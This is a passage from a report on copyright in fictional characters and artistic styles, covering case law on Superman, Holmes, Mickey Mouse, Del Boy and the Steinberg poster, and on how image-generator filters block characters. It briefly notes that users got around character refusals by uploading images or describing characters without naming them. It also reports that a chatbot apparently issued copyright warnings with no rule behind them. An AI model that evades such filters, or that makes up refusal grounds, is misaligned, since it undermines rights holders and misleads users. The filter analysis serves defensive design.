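ABC's lawyers went through the traits that Hinkley and Superman share and dismissed each one as an idea. Newman rejected this method even though he ruled for ABC. A character, he wrote, is "an aggregation of the particular talents and traits" that its creator selected, and the combination can be expressive even when no single trait is. Otherwise only an exact copy would infringe. This seems logically right, since a poem can be protected even though each of its words is free to use.

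Almost any genre character fits the same description. A detective with a trench coat, a bottle in his desk, a failed marriage and a client he shouldn't trust is also a combination of common traits, and whoever published him first could claim to own much of the genre. Longer lists make the problem worse, because a long enough list makes any character look unique. If half of all screen spies have each of six traits, and the traits are independent, one spy in 64 has all six. With twelve such traits, it is one in 4,096.

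In practice the traits are not independent. A spy who wears evening dress is more likely than other spies to drive a sports car, because the two traits often appear together in the genre. Multiplying their separate frequencies therefore exaggerates how rare the combination is, so its rarity has to be measured by how often the traits occur together.

Courts require similarity in the particular way an author combined traits, and they reject claims that lack it. Anna Biani, who had invented characters for an online role-playing forum set in Victorian London, sued over the television series *Penny Dreadful*. Its heroine Vanessa, like Biani's Charlotte, is a pale, beautiful, dark-haired witch who defies convention. Biani had named Eva Green as the actress who resembled Charlotte, and Green played Vanessa. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Ninth Circuit Ponders Striking Similarity or Penny Dreadful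 Coincidence*, the trial court found it plausible that copyright protected Biani's characters. The Ninth Circuit still ruled against her, holding that the shared traits were too general and noting that Charlotte kills without remorse while Vanessa murders nobody. Green had already played a witch in a well-known film, so both sides could have thought of her independently. Biani had also matched Vanessa with parts of three different characters, which the court compared to blending them in a cauldron. MGM similarly drew its matches from five films, but they were far more specific.

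This reply works for extreme cases but leaves the middle uncertain. In 2014 a judge declined to dismiss MGM's suit over *Section 6*, Universal's planned film about the early days of British intelligence (Scarinci Hollenbeck, *James Bond Knockoff*, 2014). That ruling only let the case continue, but a studio would have had trouble predicting even that. Hong reads a January 2026 ruling about *Top Gun* as a sign of how limited "selection and arrangement" claims are. These claims rest on how an author chose and combined unprotected elements.

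Courts also disagree about whether founding a genre strengthens a character's protection. Kenyon counted the fact that the Bond films had founded a genre as a reason to protect them. Newman observed that Superman had popularised traits now "widely shared within the superhero genre", and treated those traits as free for others to use. Both can be right if, by the time of each case, imitators had copied Superman's powers more widely than Bond's particular mixture of traits. A developer could check this by counting how often the traits occur together in works unconnected with the character.

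Needham tried something similar for Honda with a montage of clips from action films. The montage also included a Diet Coke commercial that looked very much like Bond. MGM explained that it had demanded the commercial's withdrawal and that Coke had agreed without a lawsuit. Such a count therefore partly reflects how actively an owner has driven imitators away.

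## Sherlock Holmes, Mickey Mouse and Del Boy: boundaries that change with date and country

Copyright expires one work at a time, so when a character appears in sixty stories over forty years, some of his features enter the public domain before others. The boundary also depends on the country, because national courts disagree about whether copyright can protect a character at all.

### The early Holmes and the late Holmes

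Arthur Conan Doyle published 56 short stories and four novels about Sherlock Holmes between 1887 and 1927. By 2014 the US copyrights had expired on all but the last ten stories, which would expire between 2018 and 2022. Leslie Klinger was co-editing an anthology of new Holmes stories and wanted to use the detective as the older works depict him. Conan Doyle's estate had collected $5,000 from the publisher of Klinger's previous anthology, and it warned the new publisher not to expect Amazon and other booksellers to stock an unlicensed book. Klinger asked a court to declare that he didn't need a licence.

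The estate argued that Holmes and Watson were "round" characters, whom Conan Doyle kept developing until his last story, while "flat" characters are complete when they first appear. By this argument, a round character stays protected until the copyright on the last story that shaped him expires. Holmes as he was in 1887 would have stayed protected for 135 years, until 2022.

Posner (2014), in *Leslie Klinger v. Conan Doyle Estate, Ltd*, rejected this for the Seventh Circuit. He treated the late stories as derivative works (works based on earlier ones), whose copyright covers only the original material they add. Only in the late stories do readers learn that Holmes has come to like dogs and that Watson has married twice. Those additions stayed protected, and Klinger could use everything else. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Leslie Klinger v. Conan Doyle Estate, Ltd* (2014), the additions at issue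 in the trial court also included Watson's athletic past and Holmes's retirement. Klinger argued that these were mere events and did not complete the characters, but the trial court replied that the law makes no such distinction.

The estate also argued that authors have less reason to improve a character if others will be free to copy its early version, just as a painter might not finish a mural if anyone could use the sketch. Posner conceded the point about the painter but replied that other artists would have more reason to build on the sketch, and that the estate's rule would encourage authors to prolong old characters instead of inventing new ones. He called the net effect on creativity uncertain, so the decision rests mainly on the lack of any legal basis for a longer copyright term.

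The estate's most relevant argument for a filter was its last, that "no workable standard" could protect the additions without protecting the completed character. Posner answered that this would be true only if nobody could distinguish the early Holmes from the late one, and in that case the late stories would have added nothing original to protect. His answer works well for details such as dogs and marriages, which a writer can leave out, but less well for a face that a studio redraws slightly every few years. The first and last versions of the face may differ plainly even though no single drawing marks the change.

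If Posner's rule is combined with the consistency requirement that the Ninth Circuit applied to Eleanor, a character can stop being protected as a character decades before the copyright in the last work about it expires. Any attribute that all versions share is in the first version, so it is among the first to become free. The attributes that later versions added stay protected, but they fail the consistency requirement because the first version lacks them.

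### Mickey Mouse, feature by feature

For Mickey's early films, US copyright lasts 95 years from publication and ends with the calendar year, provided that the owner renewed it. Let $y(a)$ be the year in which feature $a$ first appeared, and $O$ the set of features original enough for copyright. The features still protected in year $t$ are then

$$F(t) = \{a \in O : y(a) + 96 > t\}.$$

*Steamboat Willie*, Mickey's first screen release, came out in 1928 and entered the public domain on 1 January 2024. Amundsen Davis' *Disney's Icon Unleashed* and Sierra IP Law's *Steamboat Willie Copyright* describe the 1928 design. Montecito Journal's *Mickey's Gloves* traces the gloves to a 1929 cartoon, *The Opry House*, and Loyola University Chicago's *Is Disney Losing Mickey Mouse Because of Copyright Law?* gives dates for the later changes. The third column of the table applies the formula.

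| Feature | First appeared | Free in the US from | Original enough to protect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white mouse with dot eyes, a rat-like nose, a long thin tail and no shirt | 1928 | 2024 | Yes, until it expired |
| White gloves | 1929 | 2025 | No longer matters |
| Eyes with pupils | 1939 | 2035 | Doubtful |
| Sorcerer's tall pointed hat and long red robe | 1940 | 2036 | Perhaps, as worn by Mickey |
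| Three-dimensional design | 2004 | 2100 | Probably, as a whole |

The advice to leave off Mickey's gloves applied for one year. Nine more Mickey cartoons, from 1930, entered the public domain in 2026, as Axios' *Betty Boop, Mickey Mouse works enter the public domain in 2026* (2025) reported.

The traits in the last column are the hard ones to judge. Purdue Global Law School considers red shorts and a squeaky voice arguably too slight for protection. New York State Bar Association's *Steamboat Willie Enters Public Domain* treats Mickey's ears, voice and buttoned shorts as open questions. The sorcerer's hat and robe are what any sorcerer wears, and the Towle test's example of a stock character is a magician in standard dress.

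But the table lists features one at a time. By Judge Newman's reasoning about Superman, a modern Mickey with pupils, gloves, red shorts and a rounder face could be protected as a design even if each of those features were free to use on its own. A specification therefore needs entries for whole designs as well as for separate features.

Even the dates can be uncertain. Disney made *Plane Crazy* as a silent film in 1928 and later added sound. It registered the sound version in August 1930, but the title card is dated 1929. According to the wiki entry *Plane Crazy*, the silent version entered the public domain in 2024 and the sound version in 2025, and nobody knows how much the two differ.

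### Free to draw, but perhaps not to sell

Trademark law protects names, logos and images that tell buyers where a product comes from. This protection has no fixed end date, and EFF describes it as "use it or lose it." Disney uses both Mickey's name and his image as trademarks. Anyone may still use the 1928 Mickey, according to Santa Clara University's *The Courthouse of Mouse*, but not in a way that falsely suggests Disney produced, sponsored or approved the result. In 2003 the US Supreme Court ruled that companies can't use trademark law to regain control of works whose copyright has expired. *Once Upon a Copyright* points out that the ruling left room for claims that consumers were confused.

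Trademark confusion depends on where a picture is used. The 1928 Mickey is fairly safe in a new cartoon and much riskier on a lunchbox, but an output filter would receive the same image in both cases.

A 2025 lawsuit might have clarified the law on advertising. The law firm Morgan & Morgan had made an advertisement in which Mickey crashes his steamboat into a car that Minnie is driving, with a spoken and written disclaimer that Disney had not approved it. Bloomberg Law's *Morgan & Morgan Sues Disney Over Planned Steamboat Willie Ad* (2025) reported that the firm asked a court in September to declare the advertisement lawful. The firm dropped the case in November, before Disney had responded, so there was no ruling. Disney has also sued a seller of goods with elements from *Steamboat Willie*, according to Legal Newsline.

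A developer could reasonably leave trademark out of the output filter and cover it in the terms of use, since the risk depends on what the user does with the picture.

### Betty Boop was a dog

Works from 1930 entered the public domain in the United States on 1 January 2026. They include *The Maltese Falcon*, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Happy Public Domain Day to All Who Celebrate*, so anyone can now use the version of Sam Spade that Warner Bros. once tried to keep exclusive. Betty Boop's status is more contentious. She first appeared in the cartoon *Dizzy Dishes* as an unnamed singer with a poodle's ears and a black nose. By 1931 she was nearly human, and in 1932 the ears became hoop earrings, according to Plagiarism Today's *The Upcoming War Over Betty Boop* (2025).

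Fleischer Studios, which licenses Betty Boop, maintains in *Fact check 2026* that *Dizzy Dishes* shows only a "precursor" and that its copyright in the "fully developed" character continues. Reason's *Betty Boop Enters the Public Domain but Only as a Dog* (2026) compares this to the Conan Doyle estate's argument. The comparison is only partly fair, because the estate wanted to keep the early Holmes, while Fleischer Studios accepts that *Dizzy Dishes* may be free to use and claims the later design. Under Posner's rule, the owner can keep whatever the 1931 and 1932 cartoons added, if it is original enough, until the start of 2027 and 2028 respectively, but it can't keep the features that the later, human Betty shares with the dog in *Dizzy Dishes*.

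Slashdot's *Fleischer Studios Criticized for Claiming Betty Boop is Not Public Domain* reprints a passage from a reply to the company by Duke University's Center for the Study of the Public Domain. According to the reply, the copyrights in dozens of the later cartoons, including *Ker-Choo* (1932), were never renewed, so anything that first appeared in them is already in the public domain. A feature from a renewed cartoon does not enter the public domain just because an unrenewed one repeats it. A developer would have to find out which film introduced the earrings and whether its copyright was renewed.

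Ownership is unclear too. A federal appeals court found in 2011 that today's Fleischer Studios, which the founder's descendants set up in the 1970s, had not shown an unbroken chain of title to the character. The court did not say who owns her. The ruling weakens the company's threats, but it doesn't make the later design free to use, since somebody else may hold the rights.

### Del Boy as a literary work

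An English court first decided whether copyright can protect a character in 2022, in a case about *Only Fools and Horses*, a BBC comedy written by John Sullivan. Its hero is Derek "Del Boy" Trotter, a market trader in South London. In 2018 a company began staging a dinner show in which actors played Del Boy and other characters from the series at a pub quiz. The actors copied the characters' looks, voices, mannerisms and catchphrases, but the situation was new. The Sullivan family's company sued.

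In *Shazam Production Ltd v Only Fools The Dining Experience Ltd & Ors*, Kimbell (2022) had no precedent to follow, so he applied the general test for a "work" from European Union law, which has no criteria specific to characters. A work must be original, meaning it expresses its author's free and creative choices, and identifiable "with sufficient precision and objectivity". It must also fit one of the categories in the British statute, and he classed Del Boy as a literary work.

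An earlier order had required the family's company to name the features it relied on. For Del Boy there were five:

- sales patter with recurring phrases
- French used to sound sophisticated
- eternal optimism
- involvement in dodgy schemes
- sacrifices for his younger brother Rodney

The defendants called this a vague description of a type. Kimbell answered, much as Newman had about Superman, that the combination was distinctive even if some of its elements were not. He also worried that the character might owe too much to the actor, David Jason, so he watched three episodes with the scripts in hand. Del Boy's vanity, optimism and mangled French were all on the first page of the first script.

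The defendants objected that optimism is something an audience perceives subjectively. Kimbell replied that viewers may differ over whether they approve of Del Boy, but his character is there in the text. This shows that Del Boy has the trait, but people who agree on that can still disagree about whether another hopeful trader with bad French is a copy of him. Kimbell didn't have to decide such a case, because the show was meant to have a "pitch-perfect" Del Boy and copied almost everything about him.

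None of the five features is visible in a still picture. The scripts mention gold rings, medallions and flashy suits, but people would probably recognise a generated image of Del Boy by Jason's face, which is not part of Sullivan's scripts. Kimbell found support in a German ruling on Pippi Longstocking, the heroine of Astrid Lindgren's children's books. That court held that a protected literary character must combine distinctive qualities with particular external features, and that a description of appearance alone would not normally be enough.

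In England, the court also disregards whatever the defendant added. It asks whether the defendant took a substantial part of the original, judged by that part's importance to the original. A filter that lowers its score for conflicting traits, as Newman's ruling on Ralph Hinkley suggests, could therefore pass images that infringe in England. The dinner show's parody and pastiche defences also failed. Clifford Chance's *Iconic British TV character Del Boy considered a literary work* (2022) explains that the show had borrowed content wholesale and competed with the family's own musical.

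Loughborough University's *Public Domain Day 2026* (2026) notes that British copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. Sullivan died in 2011, so all of Del Boy should enter the public domain on 1 January 2082, whether a trait dates from 1981 or 2003. Conan Doyle died in 1930, so every Holmes story entered the British public domain at the start of 2001. Holmes's liking for dogs was therefore free to use in Britain for about two decades while it was still protected in the United States.

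As of 2022, Australian courts had never considered whether copyright can protect a character, according to Allens' *Only Fools Ltd infringe copyright subsisting in a character, says UK court*.

### Popeye as an abstraction

Japan's Supreme Court had taken nearly the opposite view in *1992 (O) 1443, Minshu Vol. 51, No. 6* (1997), a dispute over neckties. Since 1982 a seller had offered ties showing the word "POPEYE" above a sailor with a pipe in his mouth and one arm flexed. The owner of the comic strips argued that Popeye was a work in his own right. The court rejected this and called a comic character an "abstract concept" that readers derive from the drawings. Only the strips are works, so an owner has to identify the particular strip that someone copied.

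The court treated timing as Posner later did. Copyright in later strips covers only what they add, and a character who stays the same enters the public domain with the strip in which he first appeared. Popeye's first strip, from 17 January 1929, already showed the sailor hat and uniform, the pipe and the anchor tattoos, and the tie added nothing to these. The court counted 50 years from the start of 1930 and added 3,794 days under a special Japanese law for nationals of the wartime Allies. The copyright therefore expired on 21 May 1990. In the United States it lasted until 2025.

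In practice the ruling is less restrictive than "abstract concept" suggests. The court held that the ties had infringed the first strip while it was still protected. The picture did not have to match any frame in detail, as long as people could recognise the character from the strip. For a drawn character, Japan and the United States may often reach the same result. They differ when the copy does not closely resemble any particular drawing. Japan would not protect Del Boy's five traits by themselves, or the fact that the Batmobile carries the latest weapons. Oh-Ebashi (2024), a Japanese law firm, suggests that these limits may be one reason why Nintendo and The Pokémon Company sued the maker of the game *Palworld* over patents rather than its creatures' designs.

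The necktie seller gained little from the copyright's expiry, because two other companies had sued over the ties under Japan's unfair competition statute and the Supreme Court of Japan dismissed the seller's appeal against them. As with Mickey, another branch of law restricted sales of a picture after its copyright had expired.

### Putting dates and countries into a filter

A developer who wants to follow these rules needs a separate record for each version of a character. It should give the date and country of publication, the features the version introduced, a judgment on whether they are original enough to protect, and the date each feature leaves the erase set in each country. Most of those removal dates are known years ahead, so the developer can schedule the changes, but it is much harder to predict whether a trait has become standard in its genre.

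An output filter suits boundaries that change with date and country better than erasure. A service can easily delete an entry from a filter on 1 January, and it can apply different entries to requests from different countries. An edited model behaves the same way everywhere, and to restore a feature the developer has to return to an unedited copy and repeat the edit with a narrower target. Erasure makes more sense for a design that has decades of protection left in every country where the developer operates.

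Erasing the name "Mickey Mouse" removes both the 1928 mouse and the modern one. The developer could try using the 1928 design as the anchor, so that a request for Mickey produces the public-domain version. But the experiments in *SELECT* suggest that much of the modern Mickey would remain with an anchor so close to the target.

The test images have to differ in features that were introduced at different dates. One useful pair is the 1928 mouse with gloves, which the filter should pass in the United States, and the full modern design, which it should block. A classifier that accurately labels both "Mickey Mouse" can't make that distinction. Mice with one later feature added, such as pupils, should go to a human reviewer until a court rules on them.

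Choosing which country's rules to apply is harder than storing the dates, because a user in Tokyo can make a picture and publish it in New York a minute later. Applying the strictest country's rules everywhere would avoid this, but it would have kept Popeye from Japanese users for more than 34 years after his copyright expired there. The user's location is a workable default if the service shows which country's rules it applied. Developers may need settings by country anyway, because courts issue orders for their own territory, as Chinese courts have done over the superhero Ultraman.

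## Style without the character: the Steinberg poster and the Ghibli images

People also ask image generators to imitate the style of an artist or a studio without including any of its characters. Copyright generally does not protect a style as such. A federal court in Illinois held in 1972 that an artist may use the same subject and style as another, as long as he doesn't substantially copy the other's "specific expression of his idea".

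The rule is hard to apply because a style never appears on its own. It consists of choices about line, colour and layout, which are part of the expression in any particular picture. Section 102(b), which lists what copyright leaves free, doesn't mention style. Learned Hand's series of abstractions applies to pictures as well as plots. "Sketchy and whimsical" fits thousands of drawings, "a whimsical view over a city towards a red horizon" fits far fewer, and a detailed enough description fits only one.

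### The view from Ninth Avenue

Saul Steinberg drew *View of the World from 9th Avenue* for the cover of *The New Yorker* of 29 March 1976. *Illustrations for Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (Fisher, 2014) lists the materials as ink, pencil, coloured pencil and watercolour. The drawing shows the view west over four detailed blocks of Manhattan to the Hudson River. Beyond the river, on a smaller scale, New Jersey is a brown strip, the rest of the United States is a green patch with a few place names, and China, Japan and Russia are flat shapes under a red horizon.

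Columbia Pictures advertised *Moscow on the Hudson*, a film about a Muscovite who defects in New York, with a poster that looks east rather than west. The three main characters stand in front of about four blocks of Manhattan. London, Paris and Rome appear across the Atlantic, each with one landmark (the Leaning Tower of Pisa represents Rome), and Moscow is on the horizon. Columbia's art director had hung Steinberg's poster in his office, and he told the artist he hired to use it to give the film's poster a more recognisably New York look.

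In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.*, Stanton (1987) ruled for Steinberg without a trial. He asked whether an average lay observer would recognise Columbia's poster as taken from Steinberg's cover. The table shows how he treated the features the two pictures share.

| Shared feature | Stanton's treatment |
|---|---|
| The world as a self-centred city-dweller sees it | An idea, free to use |
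| Buildings, cars, pedestrians, lamp posts and water towers | Free as subjects, but Steinberg's way of drawing them counted |
| *The New Yorker*'s typeface | Outside copyright, but it strengthened the impression of copying |
| Sketchy, whimsical drawing | Counted, as style |
| Spiky, childlike block lettering | Counted, since only copying could explain it |
| A thin blue wash for the sky and a red band for the horizon | Counted |
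| A view straight down a wide two-way street that crosses two avenues | Counted, as a choice of perspective and layout |
| Particular façades, ornaments, shadows and a streetlight, including Steinberg's mistakes | Counted |

Columbia argued that the street scene was stock material. Stanton agreed that any drawing of New York blocks would probably have water towers, but most of the city's cross streets are one-way, so Columbia's artist didn't have to draw a two-way street. Steinberg had also invented his buildings, so the two artists couldn't have arrived at the same façades by drawing the same real ones.

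The differences did not help Columbia the way Ralph Hinkley's had helped ABC in the Superman case. Columbia's poster had three realistic figures, a detailed Moscow and a view in the opposite direction, but the artist had designed the map separately and then laid the figures over it. The figures covered part of the copied drawing without changing the rest. A filter that lowers its score for conflicting traits should therefore check whether those traits alter the matching part of the picture or only appear next to it.

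### How much the style contributed

Stanton began by comparing the posters' styles, and he called their stylistic relationship significant because "style is one ingredient of 'expression'". On its own, that sentence seems to contradict the usual rule, but he didn't rest the decision on style alone. He found the strongest similarity in the rendering of the city blocks.

He also used style as evidence of copying. A drawing of New York's streets doesn't need spiky lettering, so its presence suggested that it came from Steinberg's poster. Such evidence matters less for image models, because a developer can already assume that the model had access to famous works.

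Many people had published posters that depicted other places in the manner of Steinberg's New York. Stanton saw no evidence that any of them infringed, since they borrowed Steinberg's idea and none was a close copy. He said this while rejecting an argument that Steinberg had tolerated imitators for too long, so it isn't a ruling on those posters, but it suggests that the joke and the general manner were not enough to infringe without the particular blocks. Columbia's poster might well have infringed even in a different drawing style if it had kept the invented façades and misplaced shadows. A filter could follow this reasoning by letting a match in style raise the score only when specific details also match.

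### Living artists and "broader studio styles"

OpenAI introduced the image generator built into its GPT-4o model on 25 March 2025. Users soon turned selfies, family photographs and memes into pictures that looked like stills from the films of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company founded by Hayao Miyazaki. The University of Sydney's *ChatGPT's Studio Ghibli-style images show its creative power* (2025) describes the images' soft pastel palette and says that demand crashed the system. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, changed his profile picture to a Ghibli-style portrait.

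OpenAI already had a policy on styles. In June 2023 its deputy general counsel, Che Chang, told a conference that the company would soon stop users from generating pictures in the style of living artists, "even though it's not legally necessary" (Eslinger, 2023, *OpenAI To Bar Users From Copying Living Artists, Atty Says*). OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* then described a refusal for such requests and a blocklist of living artists' names. According to The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI*, the system could also replace the name of any artist who had lived in the last 100 years with adjectives for that artist's style, but could use earlier artists' names freely.

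OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) says the company kept refusing requests for images in the style of a living artist, and calls this a "conservative approach". As the Ghibli pictures spread, the company told reporters that it "permits broader studio styles".

Under this policy, the system should have refused a portrait in the style of Miyazaki, who was alive, but drawn one in the style of his studio, so a user who wanted the look could name the studio instead. In practice, when The Decoder tested Ghibli requests for *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*, some produced pictures and others produced copyright warnings. The publication suggested that the language model might have made up the warnings without any rule behind them.

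OpenAI's distinction between living artists and studios doesn't come from copyright law, which gives neither ownership of a style. Copyright in an artist's pictures normally outlasts the artist, so a painter's name could come off the blocklist at death while the heirs still hold the copyright. Chang's remark suggests that OpenAI adopted the rule out of concern for working artists, not because it expected to lose in court.

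By Stanton's reasoning, most of the redrawn photographs probably copied little that copyright protects. The user's photograph supplied the people, their poses and the layout. The colouring, linework and way of drawing faces came from the studio's style, and nothing in them corresponds to Steinberg's façades. A text prompt is riskier because a request for a girl at a bus stop in the rain, in Ghibli style, could produce a close copy of a scene from *My Neighbor Totoro*, with Totoro standing beside her. Permission to use the style wouldn't cover the scene or the character.

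The one formal complaint in this case was about specific works rather than style. CODA, a Japanese trade body whose members include Studio Ghibli, wrote to OpenAI in October 2025 about its video generator Sora 2. It argued that copying during training may infringe copyright where the outputs reproduce or closely resemble specific copyrighted works. The studio seems to have been relaxed about the 2025 pictures. GamesRadar+'s *Studio Ghibli is "not feeling negative" about the AI Ghibli filter trend* reports that it doesn't object so long as nobody makes a lot of money from them. According to Zotomayor (2026), in *Studio Ghibli producer ignored the “Ghibli-style” AI art trend*, the producer Toshio Suzuki later said he had ignored the trend because he knew people would get bored of it.

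### The policy since 2025

OpenAI's later documents say less about styles. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (July 2025) forbids uses that violate other people's intellectual property but has no rule on styles. The *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) describes checks on the request and on the finished picture. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) adds test results for categories such as sexual content, hate and violence. Neither system card mentions artists' styles.

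This doesn't show that OpenAI has dropped the refusal, since each card describes a safety system built on the previous one. But an outsider can't tell from the cards which styles the system now refuses. The policy for prose may be stricter. Euronews' *Copyright win* (2026) reported in July that ChatGPT would no longer help users write like Hemingway. He died in 1961, so a rule that covers him isn't limited to living artists.

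May's *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well* (2026) reported in October that ChatGPT had been signing imitation *New Yorker* cartoons with the names of real cartoonists. One shows Dolly Parton and Tim Curry among heavenly clouds, with Brendan Loper's signature, "BLOPER", in the corner. A magazine's house style seems to be one of the "broader" styles that OpenAI permits, but individual artists drew the cartoons that define it. An output filter could detect the signature, but if it only erased the name, the drawing would be just as close to Loper's work and harder to trace to him.

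### What erasing Van Gogh would remove

Suppose a developer has to erase Vincent van Gogh's style from an image model. He died in 1890 and his paintings are out of copyright, so the only difficulty is deciding what the instruction means. Given the prompt "a village at night in the style of Van Gogh", the model might well produce something close to *The Starry Night*. The curving strokes belong to the brushwork and the blues and yellows to the palette, but the cypress and the crescent moon are subjects, and the placement of a tall tree in front of a low village is composition.

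An edit could remove the cypress and the moon from the painting but leave the brushwork untouched. A reviewer who knew Van Gogh mainly from that painting might then wrongly decide that the style was gone. A reviewer could just as easily make the opposite mistake and see his style in a smoothly painted vase of sunflowers, because the flowers alone can remind people of him. The erasure benchmarks described earlier include art styles among their targets but don't separate subject matter from brushwork.

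A developer could separate them with prompts that vary the subject and the manner independently:

| Prompt | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| "Sunflowers in a vase, in the style of Van Gogh" | Little, because the subject alone may suggest him |
| "A petrol station, in the style of Van Gogh" | Whether the brushwork and palette are gone |
| "A photograph of sunflowers in a vase" | Whether the edit damaged a subject he painted |
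| "A petrol station in thick, swirling strokes of blue and yellow" | Whether the look survives when the prompt omits his name |

If the last prompt still produces a picture that looks like a Van Gogh, the developer has to choose between leaving it alone and suppressing swirling strokes in general, which would affect many other painters. Palettes are even more widely shared, so removing soft pastels to get rid of the Ghibli look would also damage watercolours and picture-book illustration.

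Replacing an artist's name with adjectives avoids this choice but doesn't erase the style. The DALL·E 3 card compares "A Picasso-inspired cat with abstract features and bright, bold colors" with the same prompt minus "Picasso-inspired". The shorter prompt still describes much of what people associate with Picasso. Replacing the name may be a sensible compromise if the aim is to discourage close imitation of one person, but the filter then passes a description of the style to the model.

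Reviewers may also disagree about whether a style is present. Suzuki said of the Ghibli imitations that it takes only a little knowledge to spot a fake. If so, the model had reproduced what casual viewers recognise as the style, and someone who knew the films well would judge the images differently. Anyone specifying a style therefore has to decide whose judgment counts, as well as which components do.

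### Whether to block styles

The case for blocking is mainly that generated images could substitute for artists' work. Some artists have told OpenAI that they don't want its programs to make work similar to theirs, and Chang said the company did not want to replace artists. Bob Brauneis, a law professor quoted in GZERO Media's *What we learned from a week of AI-generated cartoons*, connects this concern to fair use, because courts deciding fair use consider the effect on the market. He argues that the effect on a particular artist could be much greater if a company optimises and markets its model to produce high-quality imitations of that artist's work. This argument is strongest against copying the artist's pictures for training. An output that takes only a style doesn't need a fair use defence, because it takes nothing that copyright protects.

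Imitation can also harm an artist who loses no sales. Steinberg offered testimony that Columbia's poster had injured his reputation because the public believed he had willingly lent his work to a commercial enterprise. The false signatures create a similar problem for cartoonists.

Opponents of blocking reply that styles are shared and often old. Columbia made this argument in 1987, when it said that thin bands of primary colour were a traditional Japanese technique. OpenAI has defended allowing studio styles by saying that people used them for "delightful and inspired original fan creations". In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, the company's Joanne Jang hopes to "responsibly increase user freedom" further. A ban would also make an image generator much less useful if, as the University of Sydney commentary says, such systems are best understood as "style engines".

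A developer can limit that loss by restricting names instead of looks. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* (2026) bars artists' names and phrases such as "in the style of" from prompts, titles and keywords for AI-generated images. Such a rule is easy to check and leaves every technique available, but anyone who can describe a style without naming the artist can still imitate it.

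Stanton's answer to Columbia about the Japanese technique is harder for a developer to use. He quoted Justice Holmes's principle that others are free to copy the original but "not free to copy the copy". Columbia's artist could have studied Japanese prints, but the evidence showed that he had used Steinberg's poster. An image model may have trained on both, and a developer can't tell which one a red band across the horizon of a generated image came from.

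## Filters on image generators: tests with named and described characters

Filters for characters have the same weakness as Adobe's ban on artists' names, because users can describe a character instead of naming it. Researchers have measured this weakness by giving image generators prompts that name a character and prompts that only describe one. Fewer studies measure the opposite error, blocking requests that break no rule.

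### Four measures, four definitions of the character

Developers who don't change the model's weights have four main ways to keep a character out of its pictures. Each implies its own definition of the character.

A list of blocked names identifies a character only by its name. TechRadar's *Disney just shut down AI image prompts for its characters* reported that Google's image tools began refusing prompts for characters such as Yoda and Elsa after Disney sent the company a cease-and-desist letter in December 2025. Some users still generated the characters by uploading a picture. Business deals also affect which names a company blocks. Disney had recently licensed its characters to OpenAI for the video generator Sora, so OpenAI could draw Elsa while Google refused, although the character and the law were the same.

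In prompt rewriting, a language model replaces the user's request with a longer one before it reaches the image model. This treats a character as a set of features, some of them defining. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, simulated the method by adapting instructions that users had extracted from OpenAI's DALL·E 3. The instructions call for a different character, with "a different specific color, hair style, or other defining visual characteristic", but leave the choice of defining characteristics to the language model. In one example, the rewritten prompt for "Mario" omits his name but keeps most of the features that make people think of him, describing a middle-aged man of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red cap, a red shirt and blue overalls.

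A negative prompt is text that tells the model what to avoid, so here the character is a list of words. At each step the model estimates the noise in the unfinished picture $x$ twice, once for the user's prompt $p$ and once for the negative prompt $n$. The system then combines the two estimates:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x, n) + w\,\big[\epsilon(x, p) - \epsilon(x, n)\big].$$

The weight $w$ controls how strongly the picture moves towards $p$ and away from $n$. He and colleagues set it to 3 for three of their models. If both prompts are the single word "Mario", the bracket is zero and the model still draws Mario, but with less emphasis than usual.

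For an output classifier, the character is whatever resembles the pictures its trainers labelled with the character's name. A video classifier has to check more than one frame. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* describes checks on the prompt, multiple frames and the transcript, although its examples are sexual material, terrorist propaganda and self-harm rather than characters.

### CopyCat: fifty characters and two measures

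He and colleagues' study, known as CopyCat, is now mainly of historical interest, because newer models have replaced the ones it tested. It set the pattern for later evaluations, however. It used 50 popular characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, and scored each countermeasure in two ways:

$$\text{DETECT} = \sum_{C \in D} d(C, I_C), \qquad \text{CONS} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{C \in D} \Pr\big(\text{yes} \mid I_C,\, s(C)\big).$$

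$D$ is the list of characters, and $I_C$ is the picture generated for character $C$. The function $d$ equals 1 if an automatic judge recognises the character and 0 if it doesn't, so DETECT counts the characters that got through. $s(C)$ is the character's general type, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse. CONS is the average probability that another model assigns to the picture showing that type, so it measures whether the user still gets roughly what they asked for. A CONS score of about 0.75 is high, and prompts with badly misspelled names scored about 0.33.

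The table gives averages over three runs on the image model Playground v2.5, with the character's name as the user's prompt.

| Countermeasure | Characters recognised, out of 50 | CONS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 0.75 |
| Negative prompt with the name | 23.7 | 0.76 |
| Negative prompt with the name and ten associated words | 20.7 | 0.72 |
| Rewriting | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Rewriting, and "copyrighted character" as negative prompt | 17.3 | 0.80 |
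| Rewriting, and a negative prompt with the name | 7.7 | 0.81 |
| Rewriting, and a negative prompt with the name and ten associated words | 4.3 | 0.81 |

Rewriting the prompts alone roughly halved the number of characters generated. The rewritten prompts that failed contained more words closely associated with the character than those that worked, which fits the Mario example. Telling the model to avoid any "copyrighted character" made no clear difference, but telling it to avoid the particular character's name and associated words helped a great deal once the rewriter had removed the name from the main prompt. The same combination cut the number of characters from between 25 and 34 to between 2 and 5 in three other image models, but only from 28 to 11 in a video model.

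The associated words are a rough list of attributes and, as such lists usually do, they include details that copyright doesn't protect. He and colleagues give "red hat" as an example of something to avoid when the target is Mario. A user who asked for a plumber in a red hat would then lose the hat, even though anyone is free to draw one. The CONS score would not drop as long as the picture still showed a plumber.

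To use this method, the developer also has to know which character to avoid. When users described a character without naming it, a negative prompt with the right name cut the number of characters recognised from 21 to about 10. In practice, the developer would first have to work out from the description which character the user meant.

### Recognisability in place of infringement

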